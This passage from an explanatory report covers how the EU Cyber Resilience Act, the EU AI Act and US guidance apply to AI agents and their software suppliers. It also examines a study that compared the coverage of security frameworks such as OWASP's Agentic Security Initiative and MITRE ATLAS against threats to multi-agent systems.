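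The Act has lighter rules for open-source software stewards. A steward is an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that provides sustained support for specific open-source products intended for commercial use. A foundation that maintains an agent framework might be one, but an individual volunteer can't be. Stewards must have a documented security policy and cooperate with authorities. They must also report exploited vulnerabilities in products they help develop, and severe incidents that affect the systems they provide for development. They can't be fined for breaking the Act's rules, which spares charities a heavy burden but leaves authorities with little leverage over a steward that neglects security.

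Someone who substantially changes a framework and makes the result available on the EU market takes on a manufacturer's duties for the part they changed, or for the whole product if the change affects its overall security. A business that removed a framework's sandbox and sold the result could therefore be responsible for the whole product. The rule doesn't apply to a person who removes the sandbox for private use.

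The Act may also help authorities find risks that no single company can see. They can ask the makers of a category of product for their bills of materials and combine these into an anonymous overview of shared dependencies. The overview could show that hundreds of products rely on one poorly funded library.

How this works in practice is still unsettled. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that on 27 July 2026 the European Commission published guidance on topics including open-source software and substantial changes. The guidance isn't binding, and TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24 hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September* notes that it came only about six weeks before the reporting duties began.

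### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act deals with suppliers mainly when their components end up in a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 25 will require the system's provider to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. Suppliers who publish tools or components under an open-source licence are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model. An agent that only processes invoices probably isn't high-risk, so its owner couldn't use Article 25 to demand this information.

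Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which include giving documentation to the companies that build on their models. Developers of open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the Act classes their models as posing systemic risk. If a company fine-tunes a general-purpose model and becomes a provider under the Act, its duties should cover only its modification.

The two laws also overlap. Some high-risk AI systems that are also "important" or "critical" digital products under the Cyber Resilience Act must go through that Act's own cybersecurity assessment.

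### US guidance

The United States has no single law on AI and cybersecurity (Future of Privacy Forum, *More Parties, More Risks, More Opportunity?*). Companies there rely mostly on voluntary guidance, though federal suppliers may have to meet security standards to win contracts.

The Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes security part of a company's overall risk management. NIST's Special Publication 800-161 covers suppliers in more detail, including how to assess and keep monitoring them, and its AI Risk Management Framework covers AI more broadly. None of these was written specifically for agents, and in early 2026 NIST was still collecting advice on agent security.

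The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has a more practical guide for buyers, Secure by Demand, which lists questions to ask a software manufacturer, such as whether it provides secure login defaults, security logs and a bill of materials. The invoice company could ask its accounting vendor these questions before signing a contract. The Future of Privacy Forum also recommends contracts that give customers audit rights and require suppliers to notify them of updates. A notification clause could require the vendor to announce changes to its tools in advance, which the company can't enforce by technical means, but it wouldn't help if an attacker made the change.

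### How much the security frameworks cover

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, March 2026) compared 16 sets of security guidance as part of a response to NIST's request for advice. It scored each set against 193 threats to systems in which several agents work together. A score of 1 meant minimal guidance, 2 meant moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 meant a direct and specific remedy. A threat counted as covered if the score was at least 2.

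The Agentic Security Initiative scored highest. It is part of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes free security guidance. The score covers five OWASP documents, including its Top 10 list of risks for agents.

| Guidance | Threats covered (score 2 or 3) | Direct remedy (score 3) |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Agentic Security Initiative | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| US Defense Department's generative AI toolkit | 62.2% | 4.7% |
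| ATFAA-SHIELD, by two Amazon Web Services employees | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI | 52.8% | 9.8% |

OWASP's 65.3% is 126 of the 193 threats, but it gives a direct remedy for only 28 of them. A reader would have to work out much of the solution for the other 98. OWASP's three-point lead over the next two is too small to mean much, because it amounts to six threats and the scores involve judgement. Its lead in direct remedies is more convincing.

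The list of threats is open to question. A language model generated about 1,700 threats, an expert in agent systems reviewed them, and Nguyen and colleagues then organised them into 193 items. Many are plausible attacks that nobody has seen in practice. Every item counts equally, so guidance loses as much for missing an obscure planning problem as for missing stolen credentials.

The method puts NIST at a disadvantage too. The researchers told the model to look for threats that differed from those already in several NIST publications, including the AI Risk Management Framework. They then scored that framework at 48.7%. The score measures how well the framework covers the threats on this list, but it probably understates the framework's usefulness for agent security as a whole.

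The abstract also says that no framework covers most of any single category of threats. This can't be right under the paper's definition of coverage, because if OWASP covers 65.3% of all the threats, it must cover at least that share of one or more of the nine categories. The intended claim may be that no category has good coverage from most frameworks, which is closer to what the paper's charts show.

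For the invoice company, the overall percentage matters less than whether a document covers the parts of the agent that the company controls. OWASP's supply-chain guidance recommends pinning by hash and using signed component lists and curated registries. The company can pin its own packages today, but it needs its suppliers to sign their components.
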